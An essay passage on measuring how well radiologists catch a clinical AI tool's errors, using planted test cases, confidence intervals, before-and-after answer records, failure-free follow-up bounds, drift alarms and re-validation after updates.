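Airports have an established way to test reviewers. Security screeners examine X-ray images of bags, hardly any of which contain a weapon. Software occasionally inserts a fake image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. This gives the airport a catch rate for each screener, and gives screeners practice at spotting threats that rarely appear in real bags.

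A hospital could do the same by mixing in old scans with confirmed bleeds that the tool had marked as clear. The software would have to identify each planted scan as a test once the radiologist had signed it off, so that nobody acted on it.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches errors. If a radiologist catches 18 of 20 planted errors, the observed rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Catching 180 of 200 would narrow the interval to about 85–94%. Testing ten radiologists on 20 planted errors each would also produce 200 results, but their average could hide one radiologist who misses half the errors.

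Suppose the hospital's safety case claims that each radiologist catches at least 90% of the tool's errors. The shortest test that could support this with 95% confidence contains 29 errors, and the radiologist would have to catch all of them. A radiologist whose true catch rate is 95% would pass less than a quarter of the time, so a fair test has to be much longer.

The hospital also needs to know how often radiologists change the tool's correct readings to wrong ones. Suppose the tool errs on 5% of scans and a radiologist catches 90% of those errors. Under the break-even rule, the radiologist can wrongly change up to about 4.7% of correct readings before review adds more errors than it removes. If the true catch rate is 68%, the limit is 3.6%.

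Results for missed bleeds and false alarms should be kept separate, because the breast-screening readers caught fewer cancers when the tool had missed them but cleared more of its false marks. Splitting the planted errors into two groups makes each estimate less certain. Catching 9 out of 10 errors is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%.

Planted errors can only test for known mistakes. A radiologist may be good at finding the bleeds that an AI tool missed last year and still overlook the ones it misses on a new scanner.

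### Recording the answer before and after

Cognitive forcing did little to reduce errors in the heart-sound and mammography experiments, but it is useful for measurement. Suppose a radiologist reads 200 scans with known answers, recording a judgement before and after seeing the AI's:

| Who decides | Errors on the 180 scans the AI got right | Errors on the 20 scans the AI got wrong | Total errors |
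|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Radiologist, before seeing the AI's answer | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Radiologist, after seeing it | 10 | 9 | 19 |

The AI cut the radiologist's errors from 35 to 19, so the hospital was right to buy it. The radiologist's review cut the AI's errors only from 20 to 19. The middle column also shows that the radiologist gave up at least four correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones.

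With only the final answers, the hospital couldn't tell whether those nine scans were difficult or the AI had misled the radiologist. A record of first answers over many cases would also provide some of the evidence of automation bias that Laux and Ruschemeier say a single decision can't provide. Radiologists may read more carefully when they know the hospital is recording their first answer, so their results could be better than in everyday practice.

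### What 3,000 cases without a failure can show

Suppose a hospital follows up 3,000 signed reports and finds no errors. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is then 3 divided by the number of cases, or 0.1%. To lower the limit to 0.01%, the hospital would need 30,000 cases without an error.

This limit applies only to that tool, those radiologists and that mix of patients. If the tool erred on 1% of the scans, the radiologists faced just 30 errors and caught them all. They could still miss nearly 10% of the tool's errors in the long run.

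Suppose the same tool errs on 20% of scans at another hospital. Even if the radiologists there are just as good and miss only 10% of those errors, 2% of reports would contain mistakes, which is 20 times the original limit. The higher error rate did not appear in the 3,000 cases, so the second hospital needs its own external validation.

### Monitoring for drift and handing over

After launch, a hospital can watch for changes in the scans that reach the tool. Suppose 8% of its 1,000 head scans a week normally come from a portable scanner. An alarm set to go off when that weekly share falls below 5.4% or rises above 10.6% would be triggered by chance about once in seven years.

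A drift alarm detects changes in the inputs, which may not affect accuracy. The tissue-image model Virchow2, for example, identified tissue accurately even though its features differed clearly between hospitals. When an alarm goes off, staff should therefore check a sample of the tool's readings before concluding that it has failed. A monitor that tracks only familiar categories, such as age and scanner, can also miss the kind of change that worries Ryan and McDermid.

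The hospital should decide in advance what it will do if the sample shows a problem. Article 26 may require it to suspend the tool, and radiologists would then have to read every scan without it. If that adds two minutes per scan, 1,000 scans a week will take about 33 extra hours. Without spare staff, the hospital will be under pressure to keep using a faulty tool.

A car travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) covers 80 metres in about four seconds, and firm braking takes roughly 40 metres. If the software asks for help 80 metres from a stop sign, the driver has about two seconds to look up, understand the problem and start braking. A safety case that relies on the driver would need evidence that drivers can do this after an uneventful hour.

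Much of this work has to be repeated after each update. AMLAS's deployment checks apply to each new version as well as the first. If a vendor updates its tool every three months and a hospital follows up 1,000 reports a month, it will reach 3,000 reports just as the next version arrives.
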